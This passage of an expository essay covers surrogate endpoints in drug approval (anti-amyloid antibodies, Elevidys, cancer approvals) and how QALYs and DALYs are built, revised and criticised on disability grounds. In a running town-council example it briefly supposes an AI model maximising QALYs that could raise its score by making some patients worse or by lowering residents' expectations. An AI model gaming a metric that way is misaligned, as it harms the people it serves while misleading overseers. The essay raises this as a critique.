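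In April 2026 a review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reached a much less favourable conclusion. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues, 2026) combined 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants. After 18 months the average benefit on a standard test of memory and thinking was 0.11 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen treated patient would do better than a randomly chosen untreated one about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* reports that 119 in every 1,000 treated patients developed brain swelling, against 12 in 1,000 on placebo, although most trials did not separate swelling that caused symptoms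 from swelling visible only on a scan. Deaths did not increase.

Nonino and colleagues concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to help patients in a way that matters. Researchers objected immediately, as described in Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026). Only two of the 17 trials tested drugs now in use, and averaging successful drugs with failed ones makes the successful ones look weaker. Jonathan Schott, a neurologist at University College London, pointed out that many of the antibodies had little or no effect on amyloid.

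Schott's point matters for judging amyloid as a marker, because a drug that leaves the plaques in place can't show whether removing them helps. The better test is whether decline was slower in trials that removed more amyloid, and a pooled analysis of 16 trials found that it was. Epocrates' *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer's progression* (2025) describes an analysis of the donanemab trial that sorted 1,582 participants into ten groups by their lowest amyloid level after treatment began. This level accounted for 87% of the variation between groups in decline on a dementia scale. But these are averages over large groups, so the figure for individual patients must be far lower. Patients whose plaques clear easily may also have a milder disease to begin with.

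The critics are right about the pooling, but even the best antibodies reduce amyloid much more than they slow patients' decline. After 18 months of lecanemab, the average patient's amyloid had fallen below the usual threshold for a positive scan, but patients still declined at almost three-quarters of the placebo rate. Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, put the typical benefit in these trials at about 2% of the range of the cognitive tests.

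Supporters reply that a small benefit may grow. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reports increasing benefits over three years. For lecanemab, EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026) reports a difference of 2.05 points after five years, up from 0.45 at 18 months on the same scale. But the placebo group ended at 18 months, so the five-year figure compares the companies' patients with people from separate studies. Patients who stay in a drug trial for five years may well be healthier than average. A better test of early treatment, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, is under way. Its registry entry lists about 3,000 participants, a placebo comparison and a completion date of November 2027.

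### Accelerated approval

Aducanumab and lecanemab both came to market through accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a marker that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. A marker used for ordinary approval is supposed to have stronger support.

The gene therapy Elevidys shows how the procedure can go wrong. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which boys lack the muscle protein dystrophin, gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die young. The full dystrophin gene is too large for the virus used to reach the muscles, so the virus carries a gene for a shortened protein. In June 2023 the FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval for boys aged four and five because biopsies of treated boys showed the shortened protein in their muscles.

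The boys had none of the shortened protein before treatment, so finding it proved that the gene had arrived and was working, but not that the protein could do dystrophin's job. Results from a placebo-controlled trial in 125 boys followed a few months later. After a year, treated boys had gained 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those given placebo 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Some secondary measures, such as the time taken to get up from the floor, looked better. In June 2024 a senior FDA official, Peter Marks, overruled his own reviewers and widened the approval to include boys who could no longer walk.

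In 2025 two teenage boys who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment. In July the FDA asked the manufacturer, Sarepta, to stop all shipments. It then allowed them again for boys who could walk, and in November it restricted the approval to those patients. Many parents opposed the restrictions because their sons were losing muscle that no later treatment could restore, and the results of a trial lasting several more years would have come too late for them.

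Companies granted accelerated approval must at least check whether their drugs benefit patients. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) examined 157 approvals of drugs the FDA had singled out as especially promising. All 52 accelerated approvals rested on surrogate markers, and the FDA required a confirming study for every one. By January 2024 companies had completed half of these studies, typically a little over two years after approval. Of the 105 ordinary approvals, 61 also rested only on surrogates, but the FDA required a study to confirm the benefit for four of them. Ten of the 61 used a marker that the FDA's table of acceptable surrogates did not list for any disease.

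### The wider record

Famous trials are a biased sample, because people remember the disasters. Two broader surveys give a fairer idea of how well surrogates perform.

In a 2024 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Joshua Wallach, Reshma Ramachandran and colleagues examined 37 markers from the FDA's table of surrogates, all for chronic diseases other than cancer. They looked for meta-analyses, which pool the results of trials, testing whether each marker was associated with an outcome that matters to patients. They found none for 22 of the markers. Wallach told MDedge that his team had expected to find this evidence because the FDA itself describes it as the minimum. A marker's place on the table is therefore weak evidence that the marker is good. A missing meta-analysis doesn't show that a marker is bad, however, and for a rare disease there may be too few trials to pool.

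Cancer drugs offer a more direct test, since researchers can check whether patients lived longer. Drug companies often win approval by showing that tumours shrank or took longer to grow. Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024), in *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, followed all 392 FDA cancer approvals from 2006 to early 2023:

| Basis of approval and later evidence | Approvals |
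|---|---|
| Approved because patients lived longer | 87 |
| Approved on a surrogate, later shown to lengthen life | 38 |
| Approved on a surrogate, later tested without showing longer life | 109 |
| Approved on a surrogate, not yet tested for survival | 130 |
| Withdrawn from the market | 28 |

Of the 147 surrogate-based approvals that researchers later tested, 26% showed a survival benefit. This count is generous, because Elbaz and colleagues counted an approval as showing a benefit if one trial was positive, even if others were negative.

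That figure probably understates how many of the drugs work. In the later tests the median hazard ratio was 0.78, so in half of them patients on the new drug died at a rate at least 22% lower than patients in the comparison group. Many more drugs reached that level than the 38 with a proven benefit, so some of the 109 may have failed only because the trials were too small. Also, patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides its effect. But the 130 untested drugs may be worse than the tested ones, because a company has more reason to test a promising drug. A drug that doesn't lengthen life can still be worth taking if it makes patients feel better, but Elbaz and colleagues cite earlier research showing that few cancer drugs do this.

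### The case for surrogates

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS who were dying while they waited for trials to finish. In 1996 it approved indinavir, the drug added in the ACTG 320 trial, because it lowered the amount of virus in the blood. Proof that adding indinavir kept people alive came about a year later. HIV was killing more than 30,000 Americans a year, and the death rate nearly halved between 1996 and 1997 as the new drug combinations spread. If the FDA had waited for evidence on survival before approving the drug, many more people would have died.

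Surrogates also make trials smaller, so fewer patients have to take a placebo or an ineffective drug. For some rare diseases, there may be no alternative to surrogates. Ayupova and colleagues point out that most rare diseases affect fewer than one person in 10,000, so researchers may never find enough patients to measure survival. Waiting for a drug also harms patients, but nobody can identify which ones, whereas the patients a bad drug kills appear in the trial report.

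Most critics accept this for a fast and fatal disease with no good treatment, but they object that regulators now use surrogates far more widely, often without the later trial that was supposed to follow. The successes in HIV also relied on a marker very close to the cause of the disease, and Concorde had shown that another marker could be a very poor guide to treating the same patients. In the NIH article, Lauer proposes making outcome trials cheaper, for example by recruiting patients through existing medical registries and using those records to follow them.

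The town's situation is very different from that of the AIDS wards of the early 1990s. High blood pressure does its harm over decades, many residents have it, and doctors already have tablets that prevent strokes. If the assistant proposes an untested way to lower blood pressure, residents can take the existing tablets while they wait for a trial.

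## How QALYs and DALYs turn illness into one number

Blood pressure tablets prevent strokes, but some people who take them feel dizzy for years. A trial report lists the strokes and the dizziness separately, so someone still has to decide whether the benefit outweighs the harm. Health economists put both on one scale by giving each state of health a value and multiplying it by the time people spend in that state. Their two main units are the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which measures the healthy life people have or gain, and the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which measures the healthy life they lose.

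### From a questionnaire to a QALY

Researchers usually start with EQ-5D, a questionnaire that takes less than a minute. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version offers three answers in each area (no problems, some problems or extreme problems), which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible health states. A 2009 version offers five answers, which gives 3,125.

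To value the health state these answers describe, researchers interview members of the public, usually with a method called time trade-off. The interviewer offers a choice between ten years in the state and a shorter life in full health, then adjusts the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. Someone who finds ten years in the state as good as seven in full health gives the state a value of 7/10, or 0.7. Full health has a value of 1 and being dead has a value of 0.

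Nobody has the patience to value hundreds of states, so researchers ask about a sample of them and fit a formula that covers the rest. The result is a value set, which converts any combination of answers into a number. For the first British value set, published in 1997, researchers asked about 3,400 people about 42 of the 243 states. The formula starts from 1 and makes these deductions:

| Area | Some problems | Extreme problems |
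|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.069 | 0.314 |
| Self-care | 0.104 | 0.214 |
| Usual activities | 0.036 | 0.094 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.386 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.236 |

It also deducts 0.081 from the score of anyone with a problem of any kind, and a further 0.269, applied only once, if any problem is extreme.

Suppose the retired bus driver has a stroke at 70. Afterwards she has some trouble walking, dressing and doing housework, but no pain or anxiety. The value of her state is 1 − 0.081 − 0.069 − 0.104 − 0.036 = 0.71. If she lives like this for ten years, she has 7.1 QALYs. If her health changed during that time, researchers would multiply the length of each period by its own value and add the results. Without the stroke, she might have lived for fifteen years with the ordinary aches of old age, at a value of 0.8, which makes 12 QALYs. She lost about 5 QALYs to the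 stroke.

This calculation doesn't include her blood pressure, because she couldn't feel it and it didn't affect her answers to the questionnaire. Estimating the QALYs gained from tablets that lower it requires a model that predicts how many strokes they will prevent. If blood pressure is a poor guide to a new drug's effects, the QALY figure will be wrong too.

Multiplying by time also assumes that people would give up the same share of their remaining life for full health, however long they have left. The interviewer asked about ten years, but researchers apply the answer to patients with six months left and to patients with forty years. Someone who would give up three years out of ten might refuse to give up any of her last six months.

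### Counting lost years with the DALY

The DALY comes from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates how much health the world's population loses to each disease and injury. It has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

To calculate the first part of a DALY, the years lost to early death, researchers use a reference life expectancy to look up how many more years a person who died at a given age should have had. To calculate the second part, the years lived with illness or disability, they multiply the years someone lives with a condition by its disability weight, which ranges from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. When they estimate a country's losses for a single year, they usually multiply the weight by the number of people living with the condition instead.

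Suppose a second stroke kills the bus driver at 80, the reference table lists ten more years of life for an 80-year-old, and her condition has a disability weight of 0.3. She loses 10 years to early death and 10 × 0.3 = 3 years for the decade she lived with disability, a total of 13 DALYs. The earlier calculation gave only 5 QALYs for the same illness because it compared her life with the one she would probably have had otherwise. The DALY calculation uses twenty years in full health as the comparison, so its total is a poor estimate of how much she would have gained if the stroke had been prevented.

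The designers had a moral reason for using a common reference. In *Which Values Should Be Built Into Economic Measures?*, Schroeder recounts an example from Christopher Murray, a leader of the GBD. Two 40-year-old women die, one in Kigali and one in Paris. If researchers used local life expectancies, the death in Kigali would count for less, because Rwandans die younger. Murray thought this unacceptable, so the GBD assigns both deaths the same number of lost years.

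Earlier versions of the DALY included two more value judgements, age weighting and discounting. Age weighting gave extra weight to health lost between the ages of 9 and 54, so a year lost at 25 counted as about 1.5 years and a year lost at 70 as about 0.7. Discounting reduced the value of future health by 3% a year. Schroeder describes a car crash that kills a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old in a country where people live to 80. The two deaths count as 50 + 40 = 90 DALYs, which discounting at 3% would cut to about 49. The GBD dropped both adjustments in its 2010 round, though many other studies still discount.

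Schroeder thinks economists have more reason to build in the values that users can't easily add later than to simply strip out as many values as they can. A minister who disagrees with age weighting can roughly undo it if she knows the victims' ages, but she would need very detailed data to replace one life expectancy with another. For the same reason, he favours adjusting QALYs and DALYs for inequality. This is sensible advice when a minister reads the figure before deciding. If an AI assistant maximised the total directly, nobody would make the later adjustments, so the council would have to settle all these values in advance.

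### Where disability weights come from

At first, a panel of public health experts chose the disability weights. In 1996 a small group of health professionals set new weights based on questions such as how many disabled people's lives would be worth extending instead of a given number of healthy people's. According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a guide to the calculations, critics objected to this method in particular, and the GBD changed its approach in 2010.

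Since then, the GBD has surveyed the general public. *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* describes surveys in nine countries, from Bangladesh to Sweden, and one online. Respondents compared two imaginary people with different conditions and chose the healthier one. The more evenly respondents split, the closer the two conditions must be in severity. Under the usual statistical model, which assumes normally distributed errors of judgement, an 80 to 20 split implies a gap in severity nearly seven times as wide as a 55 to 45 split does.

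Such comparisons show how far apart the conditions are, but not how far any of them is from death. Researchers therefore also ask people to compare a programme that prevents deaths with one that prevents a lasting illness. Someone who thinks preventing 5,000 cases does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths is in effect giving the illness a weight of 0.2.

The wording of the question matters a great deal, because judging which of two patients is healthier is different from judging whose life is worse to live. *Health and happiness research topics*, a series of essays on these measures, cites the weights for terminal cancer, which are 0.569 without pain relief and 0.540 with it. On those figures, a year of pain relief for a dying patient is worth less than eleven days of healthy life. Probably few people would agree if it were put to them that way.

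The weights can also change a lot between rounds. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* compares its own weights for hearing loss with those from two rounds of the GBD:

| Hearing loss | GBD 2010 | GBD 2013 | South Korean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.138 |
| Severe | 0.032 | 0.158 | 0.406 |
| Complete | 0.033 | 0.215 | 0.669 |

A man who lives for 40 years without any hearing loses 1.3 years of healthy life under the 2010 weight, 8.6 under the 2013 weight and almost 27 under the Korean one. New wording in the descriptions that respondents read probably caused much of the rise between 2010 and 2013. A difference in attitudes may partly explain the Korean weights, but even for mild hearing loss the Korean weight is almost fourteen times the 2013 one, which suggests that the method of scaling the answers also raised the Korean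 weights.

Hearing loss is an extreme case. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, a survey in four European countries, found that 82% of its weights fell within the GBD's margins of uncertainty. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* found that Japanese weights correlated highly with the GBD's, but about a quarter differed by more than a factor of two. People in different countries seem to agree fairly well about which conditions are worse, but less well about how much worse.

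### Choices that medicine can't settle

A doctor can establish that the bus driver has trouble walking, but no medical test can determine whether to deduct 0.069 or 0.2 of a year for it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, requires these values to come from a representative sample of the public. Most of these people have never experienced the health states they are asked to value, and many disabled people object to strangers putting a low number on their lives. The argument for asking the public is that they pay for the health service and any of them may need it.

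The public's answers also depend on the question. Time trade-off asks people about their own health. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, notes in *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* that when researchers ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many would put better quality of life ahead of more time. Questions about one's own health can also take several forms. The standard gamble asks what risk of immediate death someone would accept in return for a cure. A cautious woman might give up three years out of ten to escape a condition, which values it at 0.7, but accept no more than a 10% risk of death, which values it at 0.9.

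The questionnaire matters more than the valuation method. *Health and happiness research topics* cites research attributing about two-thirds of the differences between such measures to the questionnaire and one-third to the method. EQ-5D has no questions about hearing, sight, sleep, tiredness or relationships with other people. If the bus driver goes deaf and can no longer follow what her grandson says, her score will fall only if she reports that this makes her anxious or interferes with her usual activities. Researchers sometimes add questions for particular conditions, but this makes the results harder to compare with those for other illnesses, and people may value the original five areas differently when a sixth is added.

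People consider some health states worse than being dead, and researchers score these states differently. In the 1990s British study, interviewers asked people who felt this way about a state to imagine ten years that began in that state and ended in full health. They then asked how many of the ten years would have to be healthy for the whole period to be no worse than dying immediately. Someone who needed five healthy years to make up for five bad ones valued the state at −5/5, or −1. Someone who needed nine and three-quarter healthy years to make up for three bad months valued it at −9.75/0.25, or −39. In an average, that one answer would cancel out the answers of 39 people who thought the state was as good as full health. The researchers therefore divided the healthy years by ten instead, which changed −1 to −0.5 and −39 to −0.975.

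They had a statistical reason for doing this, but the choice also determined how much extreme suffering can count. The worst state on the questionnaire was scored −0.594. The lowest possible answer in the newer method is −1, so it can't distinguish a state slightly worse than that from one a hundred times worse. The DALY scale has no values for states worse than death. Negative values also mean that a system maximising QALYs would count each extra year of life in a state rated below zero as a loss, whether or not the patient wanted to live.

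Adding up QALYs across a population applies a further moral rule, that equal totals are equally good. Ten more healthy years for one person count the same as one more healthy year for each of ten people, or a 0.1 gain in health-related quality of life lasting one year for each of a hundred. Few people accept this rule without exceptions, and neither does NICE. Its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that NICE committees multiply QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 when a treatment is for a sufficiently severe condition. The rule also assumes that a score of 0.7 means the same for one person as for another, and some economists doubt that answers to time trade-off questions can support such comparisons.

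### Britain's new value set

By 2026, the British values for health states were more than thirty years old. Researchers had published a replacement set for England in 2018, but NICE declined to use it after independent reviewers raised concerns about the quality of the data and the modelling. NICE instead asked researchers to convert answers from the five-level questionnaire into estimated values on the old scale.

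*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) presents the replacement, which draws on interviews with 1,200 adults about 102 health states. Anxiety, depression and problems with usual activities now lower a health state's value by relatively more than before, and problems with mobility and self-care by relatively less. NICE adopted the new set on 27 August 2026 (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). It will not reopen old decisions just because the values have changed.

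The new set makes the population look healthier. In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) used several methods to score the answers 7,169 adults gave in a 2017 survey. The average score was 0.833 under NICE's former method and 0.891 under the new set. In a town of 100,000 adults, that difference would add almost 5,800 QALYs a year without any change in residents' health. Cheng and colleagues point out that no external standard could show which figure is more accurate.

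Two sets can give similar averages overall but very different values for the sickest people. The rejected English set gives the same respondents an average of 0.885, very close to the new set's average. But for those who described their health as very bad, the average is 0.313 under the English set and 0.243 under the new one, mainly because the two sets weight severe pain differently.

The change also alters which treatments look worthwhile. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions. The estimated benefit of cancer drugs rose by an average of 12.5%. The estimated benefit fell by 37.5% for drugs that improve quality of life in other conditions without extending life, such as migraine and eczema treatments.

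This happened because the new set raises most values and brings them closer together by raising the worst states the most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor state of health goes from 0.5 to 0.65 and a better one from 0.7 to 0.78. A drug that gives a patient an extra year in the poor state used to produce 0.5 QALYs and now produces 0.65. A drug that moves her from the poor state to the better one for a year used to produce 0.2 and now produces 0.13. If this second drug costs £5,000 a year, its cost per QALY rises from £25,000 to about £38,000. NICE normally pays up to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, so the drug moves from the bottom of that range to above it.

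NICE acknowledges that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could be worse off, but it doesn't expect much effect on which treatments they can get. Many of these drugs have small benefits, so a modest price cut would bring them back within the limit. Lamb, writing for the drug industry's trade association, thinks patients could lose access to some medicines. The estimate for drugs that only improve quality of life comes from eleven results, so the true average could be quite different from 37.5%.

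The new set is not arbitrary, because public attitudes to mental illness have changed since the early 1990s and it would be odd to keep using the old answers forever. It also corrects a technical fault. Mumford, Candlish and colleagues, in *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, looked at all 12,500 ways one answer on the questionnaire can get one step worse. The value went up in 11.4% of them under NICE's former method and in none under the new set. An assistant that maximised the old score could therefore have raised it by making some patients slightly worse.

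### Why governments keep using them

NICE divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it produces, which lets a committee compare a cancer drug with one for migraine. The GBD uses DALYs to compare the harm from conditions as different as malaria and depression. Without a common unit, committees would still have to choose between patients, and the best lobbyists would probably sway them more. A common unit doesn't remove politics. In 2026, NICE raised the amount it will pay for a QALY. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports the industry's estimate of how many people this could help.

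People can also criticize the assumptions behind QALYs and DALYs. For example, anyone can look up the 2010 disability weight for complete hearing loss, which is 0.033, and argue that it is far too low. A smartwatch owner can't challenge her readiness score in this way because the formula behind it is secret.

The town's council could use this method to decide about the tablets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tablets prevent one stroke for every 25 people who take them for ten years, and that a stroke reduces a person's total by 5 QALYs, as the bus driver's did. The average benefit is 5/25, or 0.2 QALYs per person. If the tablets also make everyone a little dizzy (real tablets affect only some people), and the dizziness takes away 0.02 QALYs a year, the loss over ten years is 0.2 QALYs, which exactly cancels the benefit. A councillor who thinks 0.02 is too high can dispute it, and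 at 0.01 the tablets are worth taking.

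## Disability, adaptation and fairness in valuing healthy years

A councillor who thinks the deduction for dizziness is too large can change it and redo the sum. Other objections are to the scale itself. Some philosophers doubt that its values measure well-being at all, and many disabled people object that it counts another year of their lives for less than another year of someone else's.

### Health or well-being?

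The philosopher John Broome holds that the burden of a disease is all the well-being people lose because of it. A man too ill to work loses his wages, and perhaps his friends and self-respect. Broome thinks a measure of the harm done by disease should include these losses, even though they aren't changes in health. He also denies that a type of health state has a fixed value. The harm asthma does depends partly on whether people live in damp housing, and nobody can work out how much of it is due to the lungs alone. If he is right, a figure such as 0.93 for asthma doesn't measure anything.

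Hausman accepts the point about circumstances but thinks health economists can work around it. They could average over circumstances, using V(h) = Σ fᵢvᵢ(h), where vᵢ(h) is the value of health state h in circumstance i and fᵢ is how common that circumstance is. Suppose asthma has a value of 0.95 in a dry home and 0.75 in a damp one, and nine in ten asthmatics live in dry homes. The average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.93. They could also pick a standard circumstance, such as a dry home, and use 0.95 for everyone with asthma.

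Either figure would work for comparing asthma with malaria across the world, but the town's assistant has to choose whom to help. A tenant in a damp flat would gain 0.25 QALYs from each year without asthma, but the assistant would count her gain as 0.07.

Hausman mainly disagrees with Broome about whether the burden of disease should be measured as a loss of well-being. Many people with paraplegia adapt and live excellent lives. If the severity of a condition is the well-being it takes away, paraplegia is hardly a disability for them, which is difficult to believe. Hausman thinks it is a serious disability whether or not it makes them worse off, because health also matters for what people have the opportunity to do. He also objects on practical grounds that a health economist would have to forecast economic growth, technology and politics to predict a treatment's effect on well-being. Governments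 therefore let the health department pursue health while other departments run schools and transport.

That arrangement works only because somebody looks after the parts of welfare other than health. If the town's assistant advised the council on housing and buses as well as clinics, with health as its only target, nobody would be responsible for those other parts.

In his 2015 book *Valuing Health*, Hausman also argued against basing the values on people's preferences. Schönhuber (2020) sets out Hausman's reasons and responds to them in *A Defence of Health-Related Quality of Life Measurement Against Hausman's (2015) Critique*. Hardly anyone has considered whether ten years in pain are as good as seven without it, so Hausman doubts that people's answers mean much. The answers also depend on what people believe as well as what they want. A pianist who wrongly thinks a condition would stop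 her playing will give it a very low value, and the survey can't separate her love of the piano from her mistake. Hausman would rather study the goals behind such preferences directly. He also notes that preferences change once people have lived with a condition.

Schönhuber replies that imperfect judgements are still evidence about well-being, and that tracing the reasons behind everyone's answers would take too much effort for the accuracy gained. He concedes that changing preferences limit what these values can do, and wants them to be part of a broader system of health measures. This is a reasonable defence of asking people, but such a system doesn't provide the single score that a maximiser needs.

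Hausman proposes valuing a health state by how far it limits people's activities and how much distress it causes. In *Calculating QALYs*, MacKay argues that a government could justify this to citizens who disagree about the good life. It could not justify a measure of pleasure in the same way, because people who run marathons or raise children may reasonably think the stress and discomfort worthwhile. But MacKay doubts that anyone can compare limits on activity without taking sides, for example when deciding whether losing the ability to walk is worse than losing the ability to follow a conversation. He therefore suggests treating a survey of preferences as a fair procedure for settling a reasonable disagreement, much like a vote.

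But people who lose a vote can campaign to reverse it. If the values are legitimate for this reason, residents need a way to challenge them, and an assistant that applied the values without allowing appeals would not provide one.

### The disability paradox

The public's answers are also a poor guide to how disabled people rate their own lives. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with serious and lasting disabilities, 54% described their quality of life as good or excellent. They called this the disability paradox, because most outsiders would expect such lives to be miserable. But nearly half did not rate their lives this highly, so the interviews don't show that disability makes no difference to quality of life.

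Jason Riis and colleagues tested outsiders' expectations more directly in 2005. For a week, 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 similar healthy people answered repeated prompts about their mood on a handheld computer. The two groups' average moods were about the same, but healthy people who imagined being on dialysis predicted much worse moods than the patients reported.

Studies that follow people for years have found more lasting harm. Richard Lucas reported in 2007 that life satisfaction in German and British surveys fell by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations when people became disabled, and hardly recovered. In 2008, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated from British data that people regained 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was. Daily mood may recover more fully than satisfaction with life as a whole, and some people in the surveys probably had illnesses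 that kept getting worse. Disability often seems to lower well-being, but by less than outsiders expect.

Part of the gap arises because people mispredict what life with a disability would be like. People who imagine paraplegia tend to think of the wheelchair and the first terrible months, and forget that they would still have lunch with friends five years later. Peter Ubel and colleagues found in 2005 that people rated life with paraplegia more highly after thinking about how their feelings had changed since an upsetting event.

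Much of the rest is probably real adjustment, as people learn to drive with hand controls, change jobs and take up new interests. Disabled people may also use the scale differently, so that eight out of ten means eight for someone in their position. Researchers can check this by asking everyone to rate the same fictional person. If disabled respondents give her a seven and other people give her a six, disabled people's ratings of their own lives may be about a point too generous by comparison. Questions about current mood leave less room for such shifts, and the dialysis patients did well on those questions.

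Asking people who have lived both with and without a health condition doesn't settle whose valuation of it is right. Dylan Smith and colleagues reported in 2006 that people living with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen for waste, valued life with one more highly than people whose colostomies had been reversed did. The former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or the current patients may have persuaded themselves that their lives are better than they are.

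The economist Amartya Sen worries that people with very few options learn to want very little. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of widows, who were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen also points out that people in Kerala report far more illness than people in Bihar but live much longer. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not protest until they learned from a government programme that things could be different.

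Sen and Nussbaum would judge people's situations by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Low expectations do not easily distort such a measure, but it is hard to reduce to one number. MacKay notes that the developers of a mental health questionnaire based on Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities argued against using it to produce QALYs.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing disabled people's contentment as resignation. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that physical disability is a difference that doesn't by itself make people worse off, although prejudice and inaccessible buildings often do. Anyone who dismisses a deaf woman's satisfaction as resignation must already believe that deafness is bad for her, so the dismissal can't be evidence that it is. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu reply that if deafness were only a difference, it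 would be hard to explain why deafening a hearing child is wrong. Barnes answers that changing someone so drastically without consent can be wrong even if it leaves them no worse off.

Barnes can be right about many disabled people and Sen about the widows. In Bengal and Bihar, hunger and early death were evidence that something was wrong, whatever the widows said about their lives. There is no comparable evidence that a deaf woman with a job, friends and a shared sign language is mistaken about her own life. Many people also become disabled as adults and know what they have lost. Resignation more plausibly explains the satisfaction reported by someone who has spent thirty years in an institution and never been able to choose when to eat.

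The council still has to decide whose answers to use. *Disability and Health State Utility Values*, from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, rejects the defence that surveys of the general public already include disabled people, on the grounds that a minority's views have little influence on an average. Using disabled people's own answers would correct this. But an assistant that maximised the ratings in those answers could persuade residents to expect less instead of recommending a ramp, if persuasion cost less.

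### Twenty more years

Suppose two residents aged 50, a woman and a man, have the same cancer, and a drug would give each of them 20 more years. The woman would live those years in full health and gain 20 QALYs. The man uses a wheelchair and has a health-state value of 0.7, so he would gain 14. If the council can afford to treat only one, an assistant maximising QALYs will always choose the woman. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because the man has already had the bad luck to be disabled and has less chance of being saved as a result.

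The council could raise the value of the man's health state, but then a treatment that let him walk again would count for less:

| Value of his health state | 20 more years of life | 20 years with the disability cured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 QALYs | 6 QALYs |
| 0.95 | 19 QALYs | 1 QALY |
| 1 | 20 QALYs | 0 QALYs |

In what health economists call the QALY trap, a single number has to express both how much a disabled person would gain from a cure and how much it matters that they stay alive. Someone can consistently think that a man who can no longer walk would benefit greatly from walking again and that his life is worth saving just as much as that of a woman who can walk, but no single value fits both beliefs.

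The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, concluded in 2019 that the evidence of discriminatory effects was strong enough to cause concern. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses the value of new drugs in the United States, replied that patients deserve to know whether a treatment improves their quality of life. It also accused the council of assuming that any price a drug company sets is fair.

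The effect doesn't always disadvantage disabled people. In *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) looked at 11 published analyses of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In nine of them, the treatment produced more QALYs or was better value for money in the disabled group. This makes sense, because a patient at 0.5 can improve a lot, while a patient at 0.9 can't gain more than 0.1 a year. Ma and colleagues conclude that QALYs don't inherently disadvantage disabled patients. They are right that there is no general bias, but the man with cancer is still at a disadvantage because his drug extends his life without reducing his disability.

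Alongside the QALY, ICER now reports the equal value of life-years gained (evLYG), which gives every added year the same value, whatever the patient's health. ICER sets that value at 0.851, an average for the US population, so each cancer patient would gain 20 × 0.851, or about 17 evLYGs. Health improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs, so curing the man's disability in those years would still count.

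Equal treatment has a drawback. PIPC, an American advocacy group, points out that the evLYG gives less value to better quality of life in the added years. A drug that gave the man 20 years at 0.7 would score the same as one that gave him 20 years at 0.9, though he would surely prefer the second. Unlike a committee, an assistant with one target can't look at both figures and discuss any conflict between them.

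American law forbids some uses of QALYs. Since the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the U.S. Code's *Limitations on certain uses of comparative clinical effectiveness research* has barred Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover or how much to pay. It still lets officials compare how well alternative treatments extend the lives of people with a particular disability. Since 2022, the U.S. Code's *Negotiation and renegotiation process* has barred officials negotiating Medicare prices with drug companies from using such evidence in a way that treats extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life as less valuable.

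A broader rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024), followed in May 2024. It applies to organisations that receive federal health funding, including most hospitals and the state Medicaid programmes for people on low incomes. They may not use any "measure, assessment, or tool" that discounts the value of extending life because of disability, if the effect is to deny disabled people equal access to a service. The rule doesn't mention improvements in quality of life, so it doesn't rule out QALYs that measure only those.

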